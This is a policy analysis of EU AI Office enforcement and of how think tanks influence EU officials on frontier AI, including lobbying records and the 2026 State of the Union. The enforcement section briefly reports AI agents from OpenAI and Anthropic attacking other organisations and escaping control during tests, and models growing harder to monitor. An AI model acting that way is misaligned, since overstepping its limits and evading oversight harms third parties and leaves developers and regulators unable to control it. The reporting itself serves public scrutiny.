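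Disclosure would help the Office ask better questions, but it would not reveal false answers. The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) therefore asked in an open letter to the European Council, which Uuk summarised in November, that the EU be able to check providers' claims itself, including how much compute they used and how their models performed. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, which could make such checks more necessary.

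### Authority and its first use

The AI Office used its new powers within a month of getting them. Mondaq dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August, which is more likely to be right because his firm represents providers of these models. The requests then led to further steps:

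- **Late August:** The Office asked leading developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor models after release. A second set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal talks.
- **11 September:** Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases (KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026)).
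- **Early October:** The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their AI systems had attacked other organisations, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It had found the documents that the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient, as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported, citing Euronews.
- **6 November:** It sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which of them affected Europe.
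- **Early December:** Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

In November, the Commission again questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI incidents. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, as the law requires, but that these gave no overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, stricter reporting duties will have only a limited effect, because a company cannot report an incident it has missed.

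Four months from first questions to a possible formal case is quite fast for a regulator but far too slow for an emergency. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, and the Commission was still asking in November which incidents had affected Europe.

There is also a dispute over whether the Act covers these incidents, since they happened during tests. Four MEPs, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Regnier replied that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. According to Bloomberg's sources, one possible legal route is to treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. This seems reasonable, because the duty to assess systemic risks includes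 risks from development, but no court has ruled on it. A formal case would help settle the question, even if the Commission lost.

Politics may limit the Commission more than the law does. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French AI-risk non-profit, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. The six months end in early February 2027, so proceedings in December or January would fall just within them.

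Voss, who belongs to the same German party as von der Leyen, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Others worry that the Office will concentrate too much on dramatic incidents. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Dagens PS that headlines should not steer enforcement and that the Commission should not put all its resources into cybersecurity and loss of control. With so few staff, every investigation of an escaped agent leaves less time for risks such as manipulation or damage to fundamental rights.

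### What member states have

France's INESIA, which the government set up in early 2025, is the body most similar to the British institute. It coordinates the national cybersecurity agency, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a group of digital experts who support French regulators. This arrangement was cheap and quick to create, but the experts still work for their original employers.

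The bodies in Germany, Spain and the Netherlands mainly supervise AI products. Germany has made its Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms and energy, the central authority for the AI Act, with a separate authority for banks and insurers, according to The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). Spain created a dedicated supervisory agency, AESIA, in A Coruña. The Netherlands has relied on its data protection authority and its inspectorate for digital infrastructure. These bodies can check whether a company's recruitment software treats applicants fairly. Testing whether a frontier model can design a cyberattack takes different skills, which in most countries are more likely to exist in the cyber agency or the intelligence services.

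National authorities exchange information in the AI Board, where all member states have a seat. At its meeting on 18 November 2026, they discussed their experience with AI literacy, supervised trials of new products, market surveillance and banned practices, according to Uuk. The Commission also presented a review of recent technical developments. Uuk does not mention governments sharing their own test results on frontier models. Some of these results would be hard to share, because national security remains a national responsibility and a cyber agency that finds a weakness may want to keep it secret. In the autumn, Virkkunen called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, which suggests that she finds the present arrangements too weak.

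### Following a warning

Suppose that in January 2027 a small security company in Tallinn finds that an American model widely used in Europe can break into hospital networks and lock their files without human help. Nobody has yet used it for that purpose. The company wants to warn the authorities.

It would first have to find the right channel. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three that the AI Office offers:

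- The complaints tool is open to everyone, but not for complaints about the duties of model providers.
- The whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a provider.
- The third channel is for companies that build their own products on the model.

If the Tallinn company has no such connection, none of the three fits. It could still email the AI Office, contact a member of the scientific panel or tell Estonia's cyber agency, but the response would depend largely on who read the message and how seriously they took it.

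The company would probably also tell the developer. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, which it defines by harm to people, property, fundamental rights or critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. A dangerous capability that has not yet caused such harm does not clearly count as an incident. A developer that signed the Code should update its safety report if its case for the model's safety no longer holds, but it may have longer to do this than to report an incident.

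Next, the AI Office would have to check whether the warning was true. It can demand documents and access to the model, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) noted that it can also interview the company's staff. But the office might not yet be able to run its own evaluations, in which case it would need a contractor, a national agency or the British institute to repeat the attack on a simulated hospital. The result could take days or weeks, depending on whether a contract and a secure site were already in place.

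ENISA and the national cyber teams would then have to protect the hospitals. They already have a network for exchanging technical warnings about attacks and software flaws, and another, EU-CyCLONe, through which national authorities coordinate during large cyber crises. These networks usually deal with an attack that has started or a flaw that can be repaired. In this case, hospitals would need to know which weaknesses the model tends to exploit, and some of that information would come from the developer's confidential files. The AI Office would have to decide quickly how much to pass on, giving hospitals enough detail to be useful without sharing so much that it could reach attackers.

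The warning could also get stuck inside a national government. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency supervises AI, a separate office is responsible for cybersecurity, and hospitals answer mostly to the federal states. Some countries are also late in applying NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, and the July plan calls for them to speed up. The AI Board would be little help because its first meeting after November is not due until March.

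Finally, someone would have to decide what to do about the model. The Commission could order interim measures to keep it off the EU market, but that would also take it away from European defenders, while criminals elsewhere could keep using it. It would be more effective for the developer to change or disable the model worldwide, as Anthropic did overnight in June on an order from the US government. The EU would therefore need the developer to cooperate, and probably the US government too. National leaders could coordinate through the Council's crisis arrangements, which governments have used in emergencies such as the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Those arrangements cover almost any kind of crisis, but they don't specify who should call the developer or what evidence would justify switching off a model that thousands of organisations use.

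Several parts of this chain work in theory. In the summer's incidents, which tested the first part, the developers filed reports, but the Commission read about some cases in the news. The later steps, from the AI Office's assessment to a decision by leaders, have not yet been tested in a real case of this kind.

### Would the think tanks' remedies help?

The Centre for Future Generations wants governments to hire AI experts at close to industry pay, because all its other recommendations depend on technical staff. If the safety unit grew from 40 to 160 people and each new specialist cost €300,000 a year, including overheads, the expansion would cost €36 million a year, a small fraction of the largest fine the AI Act allows against a big developer.

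Fairness and independence are more serious objections than cost. A specialist might earn three times as much as the lawyer who has to defend their joint decision in court, and other departments would soon ask for similar exceptions. Many of the best candidates would also come from companies that the Office supervises, and might hope to go back. Requiring them to wait a year before returning would protect the Office's independence but deter some of them. Fixed-term posts with a technical allowance may be easier to defend than a separate salary scale. Faster hiring would also help, at very little cost.

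*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* recommends that governments add AI threats to their crisis plans. Existing plans for cyberattacks, blackouts and epidemics apply whatever the cause, so they mostly cover an AI incident once a hospital has lost its systems. They don't cover the earlier stage, when the only evidence is a test result and the main decision concerns a foreign company's product. Governments could find out how much is missing by rehearsing the Tallinn case for two days with the AI Office, ENISA, a few ministries and a developer. The rehearsal would cost far less than a new institution and would show which new institution, if any, they need.

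The fastest way to get more testing capacity is to work with countries such as the United Kingdom and Canada. The EU, France, the UK and Canada already belong to an international network of AI safety institutes, which has run joint tests. But the British institute gets its access by agreement with the developers, who might share less if its findings could lead to a European fine. To avoid this, the partners could share methods and test environments freely but each collect their own evidence for enforcement. The three organisations behind the open letter also want the EU to support a Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. The EU has separately backed an initiative by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety.

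Duplication is a concern because the EU could soon have a new evaluation capacity, the AI Office's own test environments, the platform of ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, INESIA, and one or two international bodies, all looking for the same few evaluators. Some overlap is useful because a second laboratory can catch the first one's mistakes. But twenty-seven national institutes would be wasteful, and a small country would gain more by sending two experts to a shared team than by opening its own office.

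The AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models and also promotes what the European Commission calls "an innovative ecosystem of trustworthy AI". More staff would not resolve the conflict between these two tasks. Even Abate's job as scientific adviser covers both innovation and the testing of models. An official who hopes that a European developer will succeed, or that an American one will grant ENISA access, has a reason to be lenient with that developer. Benifei wants the Office to have "operational independence" as well as more resources.

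The Commission's defenders can fairly argue that people who work with developers every day understand the technology better, and that a separate agency would need a new law and several years. But the Commission could separate the two tasks within the AI Office much sooner, by giving the safety unit its own budget and keeping officials who fund or negotiate with a company out of decisions about it. It could also publish a summary of each evaluation, with trade secrets removed, so that outsiders could judge whether the Office had favoured any company.

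## How do think tanks reach senior officials?

A plan to separate the AI Office's two tasks, or to quadruple its safety staff, needs a supporter inside the institutions. Think tanks publish their reports, but few senior officials have time to read a hundred pages about AI. So think tanks also brief officials in private, run workshops, host lunches, help organise events in Parliament and answer the Commission's consultations. Some think tank staff later take jobs in the institutions.

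### Private briefings

At a private briefing, one or two researchers typically meet an official and perhaps a few colleagues for an hour or less. They hand over a short paper or some slides and ask for something that the official has the power to do:

- An adviser in a commissioner's cabinet can put an idea to the commissioner, or add a line to a speech or draft law.
- A director-general, who runs a Commission department, can assign staff to a subject or order a study.
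- A national ministry can change its country's position in the Council, or act by itself on energy, tax and security.
- A diplomat at a permanent representation, a member state's mission to the EU, can propose wording during negotiations and explain what other governments might accept.

Negele and colleagues want an AGI Preparedness Report. It needs a mandate from the Commission President, so her cabinet would be the natural people to brief. A national official could at most ask a prime minister to raise the idea at the European Council.

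The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) says it regularly gives briefings of this kind, but its announcement about Arq doesn't name any officials or mention any requests. The group behind the Transformative AI Strategy also offers briefings.

### What CFG promised and what it reported

CFG gave more detail about its scenario project on Manifund, a website where projects seek money from donors. It proposed a dashboard linking the five scenarios to indicators such as world GDP and unemployment, along with workshops and briefings to present the scenarios to policymakers. CFG argued that the dashboard would make the work credible and the meetings would give it reach, and that without more money it would have to choose between them. It was also in a hurry because it expected the start of the EU's 2025–2029 term to set the agenda for years.

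The ACX grant was for the modelling and the dashboard. CFG asked other donors to help pay for more briefings, events in Brussels, visits to EU institutions elsewhere, and versions of the scenarios for defence, democracy and economic policy.

In its final report of 30 July 2026, CFG said it had held interactive sessions and briefings with officials from the Commission, national governments and international organisations. Staff took the officials through the five scenarios and discussed with them what each would mean for their policy areas. A finance ministry official, for instance, might have compared tax revenue in the Plateau and Takeoff scenarios. CFG then drew on their questions to update the scenarios.

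CFG did not say when the sessions took place, how many there were or which departments were involved. It spent €239, less than 1 per cent of the grant, on travel and hospitality, but this is weak evidence of how many sessions took place, because many of the relevant officials work near CFG's Brussels office. CFG mentioned work on the dashboard but did not say whether officials had used it. It named the April report on twenty policy options as the main output.

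The results CFG listed were the updated scenarios, the April report and the sessions, all of which were its own work rather than anything officials did afterwards. In its pitch, CFG had gone further and claimed that the scenarios had "already influenced thinking" at the OECD, the Commission and national governments, but it gave no example. CFG could easily have tested this by asking participants before a session which future they were planning for, and asking again three months later.

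A scenario workshop can also influence officials through the assumptions its scenarios share. AI keeps improving in all five of CFG's scenarios, so officials who spend a morning debating which is most likely may come to accept that assumption without discussing it.

### A comparison from the British parliaments

García Martínez of ControlAI, a British campaign group, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, as she describes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons, and about as many sat in the House of Lords. The rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She also held eight meetings with only parliamentary staff.

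She began by looking for parliamentarians who were interested in AI. This was slow, so she started writing to others too and followed up persistently. More of them agreed to meet than she had expected. At a typical 45-minute meeting, she and a colleague showed the parliamentarian a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, along with the list of scientists and company heads who had signed it. She thought these names would be more persuasive than a policy adviser's own word. She also brought newspaper articles, which many parliamentarians asked to keep.

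García Martínez then asked the parliamentarians to support ControlAI's campaign publicly, which meant acknowledging the extinction risk from AI and calling for rules on the most powerful systems. At least 23 of them, or one in three, agreed. She trusts this figure more than compliments, because parliamentarians are usually too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time. Outsiders can also check who has given public support.

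The figure does not measure how much the briefings changed anyone's mind. García Martínez does not report how many parliamentarians she contacted. Those who accepted a meeting about AI risk were probably more sympathetic than those who ignored her, and some may already have agreed with the campaign. Supporting a statement is also much easier for a politician than voting for a law that their party opposes. Her estimate that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI is her impression, not the result of a test.

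CFG could not easily produce a similar figure, because Commission officials are not free to sign campaign statements. But it could report how many officials asked for a second meeting or a written proposal. García Martínez herself uses similar signs, such as offers to introduce her to colleagues.

### Lunches, round tables and events in Parliament

Think tanks use lunches and round tables to reach several decision-makers at once. The Lisbon Council (2025), a Brussels think tank, held several in the second half of 2025. One was about putting the Draghi report into practice, and brought together Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, a member of the Commission's competitiveness task force, and executives from the drug companies Roche and Novartis. At another, a Google DeepMind researcher demonstrated AI tools for science to a group that included a Polish diplomat and a Commission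 head of unit. Such a demonstration can be more persuasive than a policy paper, and it also advertises the product.

Events in Parliament need an MEP as host. Open Future's *Public AI and Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a lunch there on 13 January 2026, which Michał Kobosko and Sergey Lagodinsky hosted with Open Future, the Bertelsmann Stiftung and two other organisations. The guests included researchers, AI developers, campaigners and two heads of unit from DG CONNECT. The organisers presented a policy brief with three requests:

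- direct public investment in computing towards public AI
- put European open-source models into use where there is demand for them
- give developers legal certainty about using publicly available data, and share more high-value datasets

A host who agrees with such requests can act on them. At the end of the lunch, Lagodinsky proposed that the EU reserve part of its budget for public AI, and he will be able to vote on that budget.

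The same few officials attend many of these events. Małgorzata Nikowska, who heads the Commission's AI innovation unit, spoke at the January lunch. She had also spoken at an OpenAI event in September 2025 and at a private Financial Times round table, where the other speakers included Google's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. No host had exclusive access to her, but each could choose the topic and the other guests.

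The AGI reports are also presented at open events. Negele and colleagues presented theirs in a public webinar on 21 January 2026. According to BlueDot Impact's *Brussels AI Safety Meetup*, 47 people signed up to hear two of the authors at a community centre on 23 February. Anyone could come and challenge the authors there, but decision-makers might not be listening. By contrast, officials called the meeting for the AI Office's Expert Forum, after inviting experts to apply.

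### OpenAI's policy hackathon

On 23 September 2025 OpenAI and Allied for Startups, a lobby group for start-ups, held a "policy hackathon" in Brussels. They had officials help write proposals instead of presenting their own to them. Their paper *Hacktivate AI* lists 63 participants, who worked in seven groups for just under four hours, produced 20 proposals and presented them to more than 150 people that afternoon. Virkkunen attended the working sessions.

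Three participants came from the AI Office, and others came from the French and Spanish governments, Nvidia, SAP, Volvo and several think tanks. CFG sent two people, including Max Reddel, who now leads Arq. His group proposed giving every EU citizen €100 a year to spend on AI tools, with the EU negotiating bulk prices with providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. About €15 billion would come from the European Social Fund, which pays for training and support for jobseekers. The group estimated the possible productivity gains at €15 billion, so the programme might do little more than cover its cost.

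An AI Office official was in a group that proposed a grace period until 2030 for small companies that struggle to comply with the AI Act when they first adopt AI. The grace period would not apply in high-risk sectors. The organisers say the proposals do not necessarily reflect every participant's views, so this official and Reddel may not agree with everything their groups wrote.

All seven groups worked on how to increase the use of AI, and none worked on the safety of frontier models. Even people with no connection to OpenAI were therefore likely to propose things that would bring it customers, so OpenAI could benefit from the proposals without writing them. CFG sets the terms of discussion in a similar way when it chooses five scenarios, though it doesn't sell AI.

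OpenAI disclosed more about its hackathon than CFG did about its scenario sessions. It published the participants' names, the members of each group and the text of the proposals, which makes the hackathon easier to criticise. The hackathon also shows that a Brussels event can attract officials without promising them anonymity. It does not show how open OpenAI is about its other meetings.

### Consultations and job moves

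The European Commission regularly invites written comments before it makes policy. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) responded to one such call, for the Commission's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report. *CFG's response to the European Commission's call for evidence* answered six questions on Europe's long-term resilience, with passages on democracy, mental health and climate as well as AI, and recommended CFG's own blueprint for a CERN for AI. CFG staff promoted a similar laboratory in their submission on RAISE.

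A written reply to a public consultation is the easiest channel to scrutinise, because critics can compare what the think tank asked for with the final policy. It also gives officials material they can cite. But anyone can reply, so a submission may receive little attention unless an official already knows the author. A think tank that has already briefed the responsible unit therefore has an advantage.

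Think tanks also gain influence less directly when their people take up EU roles. Jan Brauner went from RAND to the AI Office's safety unit, and Nicolas Moës of The Future Society became vice-chair of its scientific panel. Earlier, Ann Mettler, who co-founded the Lisbon Council, ran the Commission's in-house think tank. She was later a guest at the Lisbon Council's lunch on the Draghi report. People who make such moves know which evidence officials need and whom to call, and they bring their former colleagues' assumptions with them.

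EU staff rules deal mainly with people who leave. Former officials must tell their institution about any new job they take within two years of leaving, and senior ones generally may not lobby former colleagues for one year. New recruits must declare conflicts of interest, but a strong belief that AGI will arrive by 2035 does not count as one.

### Which meetings leave a public record?

European Commission rules require commissioners, their cabinets and all Commission managers to publish information and minutes on their meetings with organisations that try to influence EU policy. Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access?* reports that this duty has covered managers below the level of director-general only since December 2024, when it was extended to about 1,100 more officials. An early count under the current Commission found 5,813 meetings.

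The European Parliament separately requires MEPs to publish scheduled meetings about parliamentary business with interest representatives and with diplomats or other representatives of non-EU countries. MEPs also declare meetings with organisations that are not on the Transparency Register, such as the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank listed in Transparency International EU's data (2025).

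| Who meets the think tank | Duty to publish the meeting under EU rules |
|---|---|
| Commissioner, cabinet member or director-general | Yes |
| Head of unit or other Commission manager | Yes, since December 2024 |
| Commission staff below management | No |
| MEP | Yes, for scheduled meetings on parliamentary business |
| National minister, ministry official or diplomat in Brussels | No general duty; national rules vary |

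LobbyFacts points out that the Commission does not proactively publish meetings with lower-level staff. This gap is important because these staff often write the first draft of a policy. A think tank could spend months helping a policy officer with a text without appearing in the records, unless it also met the head of unit.

Public records of meetings with national officials are even less complete, although these officials control much of what the think tanks want to change. Some countries, including Germany, France and Ireland, have their own lobbying registers, but nobody publishes a single list of meetings with officials in all 27 governments.

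Lists of declared meetings can also omit group events. Brando Benifei spoke at the January lunch in Parliament, but the lunch does not appear in *Brando BENIFEI* (2026), an unofficial website's copy of the meetings he declared. He did declare a speech at another organisation's congress in March 2025, so the omission may reflect uncertainty about what counts as a meeting. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, spoke at the Financial Times round table, which is also missing from the same website's *Michael MCNAMARA* (2026).

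### What the records show about CFG and Arq

Neither CFG nor Arq appears in the two MEPs' declared meetings between late October 2024 and May 2026. Several similar organisations do, as do the AI companies:

| Organisation | Meetings with Benifei | Meetings with McNamara |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 3 | 1 |
| SaferAI | 1 | 1 |
| RAND Europe | 1 | 0 |
| The Future Society | 1 | 0 |
| Pour Demain | 0 | 1 |
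| CFG or Arq | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 2 |
| Meta | 1 | 3 |

A think tank's access can depend a great deal on the politician. Benifei met the non-profits six times and the three companies twice, while McNamara met the non-profits three times and the companies eight times. McNamara also declared 19 meetings as rapporteur on the AI omnibus. He named an organisation for 18 of them, and none was a group from the upper part of the table.

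These are only two of about 720 MEPs, and both were obvious people to approach about the AI Act. CFG is absent from the lists but may still have given regular briefings, as it claims, mainly to the Commission and national governments. Arq's absence means very little, because the lists end in May 2026 and Arq became public only in June.

The records also give little detail. Benifei met RAND Europe to discuss "Digital Sovereignty" on 9 December 2025, one week before RAND and CFG published their AGI report. The entry does not include the documents RAND handed over or anything RAND asked for, so it is only a reasonable guess that the report came up.

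Some of the data is also unreliable. Only 49 per cent of McNamara's meetings are listed as being with a registered organisation, but his list shows OpenAI as registered in December 2024 and unregistered in June 2025, and is inconsistent about Anthropic in the same way. The website probably fails to match different spellings of a name, so the true percentage is likely to be higher.

Organisations' declared resources are also hard to compare. Meta has declared about €10 million a year for EU lobbying alone, whereas CFG's declared budget covers everything it does. Comparing such figures directly is misleading, according to Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists*.

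The AI team at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) had eight members, a little under a quarter of the staff. If the team also accounted for that share of CFG's 2025 spending, it cost about €1.7 million, most of which probably paid for research. The Future Society is smaller. In September 2024 it declared four people working on EU lobbying, equivalent to two full-time posts, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*. It had held seven high-level meetings with the Commission in the six years since it registered. Think tanks of this size have to choose a few officials to approach and a few moments to do it, while large technology companies can send different specialists to each department and follow a law through every stage.

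### What closed meetings offer, and what they cost

Officials accept closed briefings partly because they can admit what they do not know. García Martínez found that parliamentarians and their staff liked being able to ask "silly questions", which would be embarrassing in front of journalists or a rival party. Officials can also test an idea before their minister has approved it. García Martínez once took notes so energetically that a parliamentarian became uneasy, perhaps about having said something confidential.

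Officials also ask experts directly because formal consultation can be too slow. The American controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, whereas a Commission call for evidence normally stays open for four weeks. An official who needed to understand the controls in June 2026 had to ask someone directly.

Politicians and officials also need help because they cover so many subjects. On 4 June 2025 McNamara declared meetings on AI rules with Meta, on the AI Act and small companies, on diabetes, on obesity and on problems in the horse industry. British MPs have only three to five staff, according to García Martínez, and many of those staff work mainly on constituents' problems. Several people she met said that technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, so a meeting about its risks gave them information they were not getting elsewhere.

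But the official may hear only one side, even after several briefings, because the think tanks most interested in AGI share authors. Economists who expect AI's effects to be slow, or groups worried about data centres' electricity use, may not know about the briefings. A public hearing would usually include some of them.

Mistakes are also harder to catch in closed meetings. RAND and CFG have published conflicting figures for the EU's share of AI venture funding. Anyone who reads both reports can see the conflict, but an official who saw only one figure on a slide would have no reason to question it. When a policy changes after a series of such meetings, outsiders cannot tell which arguments persuaded the officials. Kaltheuner's account of how these meetings shifted towards building European models is useful because so little else about them is public.

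The think tanks' published reports probably contain most of the evidence they give officials, but fewer of the specific requests they make to each one. Those requests matter most to anyone trying to trace the think tanks' influence. After each briefing, the think tanks could publish their slides, the date, the institution and what they requested, without naming the official or repeating what he or she said. Officials could still ask basic questions freely, and critics could send them a response. Officials could also routinely hear from someone who disagrees before they act on a briefing.

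Some briefings would have to stay secret for longer. If researchers warned a ministry that a model could break into hospital networks, publishing their slides before the problem was fixed would help attackers. A forecast of when AGI will arrive, or a proposal for a new laboratory, would not need this extra secrecy.

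## Has this work changed policy?

Think tanks rarely publish what they ask officials for in private, so outsiders have to infer their influence from what governments do afterwards. In autumn 2026, von der Leyen gave part of her annual speech to frontier AI, EU leaders held their first strategic debate on the subject, and a special envoy proposed raising Europe's share of the world's AI compute to 15 per cent, a target that had already appeared in Europe 2031. Such similarities don't prove influence, because officials and think tanks may be reacting to the same events.

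### What would count as influence

In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, the political scientist Andreas Dür (2008) describes three ways to measure influence. Researchers can reconstruct the steps that led to a decision, but the crucial ones may have happened in private. They can ask participants who had influence, but participants may exaggerate or play down their own role. They can also compare the decision with what each group wanted, but a group can get what it wanted by luck. Dür therefore recommends combining the methods.

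For think tanks, that means looking for several kinds of evidence:

- The proposal came before the decision. A later proposal cannot have caused it, but an earlier one may have had no effect either.
- The decision reuses distinctive wording or an unusual number.
- An official document cites the think tank. This shows that someone knew the work, though perhaps only after making up their mind.
- The think tank met the responsible officials while they were working on the decision.
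- An official says that the proposal changed the outcome.
- No other cause explains the decision equally well.

If a think tank proposes in March that American developers should give Europe 45 days' notice before withdrawing a model, and a Commission text in September includes the same 45-day requirement, the Commission probably borrowed the idea. A general call for "reliable access" would be weaker evidence of influence, because anyone who followed the news in June could have written it.

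Outside events and think tanks can both contribute to the same policy. John Kingdon (1984), in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, argued that crises open short "windows" in which politicians adopt solutions that specialists had prepared earlier. An event can explain why officials acted even when a think tank's work explains which measure they chose. The details of a decision are therefore better evidence of a think tank's influence than the decision's general subject.

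### The State of the Union speech

On 16 September 2026, von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe could get the greatest value from AI without developing the frontier technology itself. In *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, Soares and Jahangir (2026) called this a major shift from the 2025 message that European AI was essential to Europe's independence. Von der Leyen also warned about hacking and self-improving models, called on Europe to "pace the frontier", and announced plans to bring the leading American developers together to discuss the risks.

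The phrase "pace the frontier" clearly comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published four days before the speech. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that von der Leyen had copied his rhetoric almost wholesale. Von der Leyen herself said the heads of the most advanced companies were telling her it was time to slow down. The speech therefore shows clearer signs of influence from an AI company than from any think tank. But a speechwriter could have found the phrase in a newspaper, so it is not evidence of a private approach by Anthropic.

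Von der Leyen's offer to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluating models, verification and early warning is closer to what think tanks had proposed. CFG's April report recommended cooperation with countries such as the UK and Japan, and in June Dada and her co-authors called for a coalition of middle powers. But von der Leyen had diplomatic reasons to mention Canada. She greeted its prime minister, Mark Carney, in the first lines of her *State of the Union 2026 Address* (von der Leyen, 2026), and his government had its own proposal for an international AI safety body.

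Her claim that Europe need not lead at the frontier contradicts the original case for CFG's large public laboratory. It fits better with Juijn's view in June that Europe should assume it had lost the race in large language models. But it also suits manufacturers who want support for using AI in their factories. Nicole Lemke of interface warned that Europe would still need enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep any advantage in using them.

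Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed how directly von der Leyen spoke about the risks, but found that her speech lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a plan for systems that nobody could show to be under human control. So on the points that matter most to the safety groups, von der Leyen took up their concerns but few of their remedies.

### The leaders' meeting in Dublin

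European Council President António Costa put AI at the centre of an informal meeting in Dublin on 13 November. In his invitation letter, quoted by Interfax-Ukraine, he said he did so because leaders had stressed in March the importance of investment in future technologies and because AI was developing rapidly. He did not mention AGI or any think tank in the quoted passages.

Costa invited two outside speakers. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, joined the discussion on competitiveness and "AI sovereignty", and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton joined the one on society and safety. A European AI company therefore got an hour with all the national leaders, the sort of access that think tanks work for years to get. The leaders also heard the case for safety from Hinton, who had been making it publicly since 2023.

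Before the meeting, von der Leyen said leaders would discuss the possibility of AI escaping control, according to Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen*. That supports part of CFG's claim that AGI preparedness has gone from a niche concern to a mainstream one. But the change began before RAND Europe and CFG published their joint report. In April 2025 the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan linked the planned gigafactories to models that might lead to AGI, as Capacity's *Inside Brussels’ blueprint to triple AI infrastructure across the EU* reported. CFG's blueprint for a CERN for AI came out three months before that plan and could have contributed to the change, but AI companies were also talking about AGI.

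The background note for the leaders listed Europe's dependence on foreign compute, models, chips, cloud services and software. According to Infocom, it also included a question about how public-sector demand could support a European AI market. Kaltheuner has argued for using public purchasing in a similar way, but a company such as Mistral would also want governments as customers.

The meeting produced few decisions. Leaders agreed to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 in Alden Biesen, Belgium, and to make its effect on society the main theme of a social summit that year. Costa said Europe needed substantial extra funding and pointed to the next long-term budget. Von der Leyen said "tech sovereignty" would need €500 billion or more in investment and promised a financing proposal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Her figure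 covers more than AI and does not match the €100 billion of European money and €1.5 trillion of private money in the Transformative AI Strategy, so it is not evidence that she drew on that strategy.

### Snabe's blueprint

On 30 November Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, gave von der Leyen a blueprint with ten initiatives. Six cover sectors: health, transport, advanced manufacturing, food and farming, defence and space, and robotics. The others cover AI models, governance, computing power and semiconductors. Each has a goal for 2030 and steps for the next year or so. ABC Color's *Von der Leyen recibe una hoja de ruta para impulsar la IA* (2026) lists goals such as having 7 per cent of Europeans use driverless vehicles and developing an AI "co-farmer" that could run whole farms.

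Snabe believes that Europe has 12 to 18 months to speed up. He cites figures showing that the United States has produced 59 of the most advanced models, China 35, and Europe, including the UK, only two. He wants Europe to concentrate on industrial AI, where its companies have engineering knowledge and data that others cannot download. He would rather fund specialised industrial models than compete at any cost with the most expensive general ones, although he also wants stronger European frontier models for research and cybersecurity.

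Some of his priorities, including computing, chips, robotics and world models, match those Juijn had set out in June. But Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which makes industrial equipment and software, so he had reason to favour robots and factories even if he had read nothing by Arq.

The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into possible conflicts of interest over Snabe's business links after non-governmental organisations complained, according to Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale*. Snabe has suspended several activities while he is envoy, including his seat on a Google Cloud advisory board.

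The blueprint represents Snabe's views and does not bind the Commission. Von der Leyen nevertheless welcomed it as giving the Commission "a clear plan", so its recommendations have a better chance of being adopted than those of most outside reports. A public consultation runs until 22 January, and the Commission will review progress in March 2027.

### Matching proposals with decisions

The table compares six proposals with the official act that most resembles each one.

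| Proposal | Published | Nearest official act | Date of act | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Preparedness Report | December 2025 | Snabe's report on industrial AI | Appointed 3 June 2026; blueprint 30 November 2026 | Weak: similar format, different subject |
| 15% of world AI compute | June 2026 | The same target in Snabe's blueprint | 30 November 2026 | Moderate: same number, but an easy one to reach independently |
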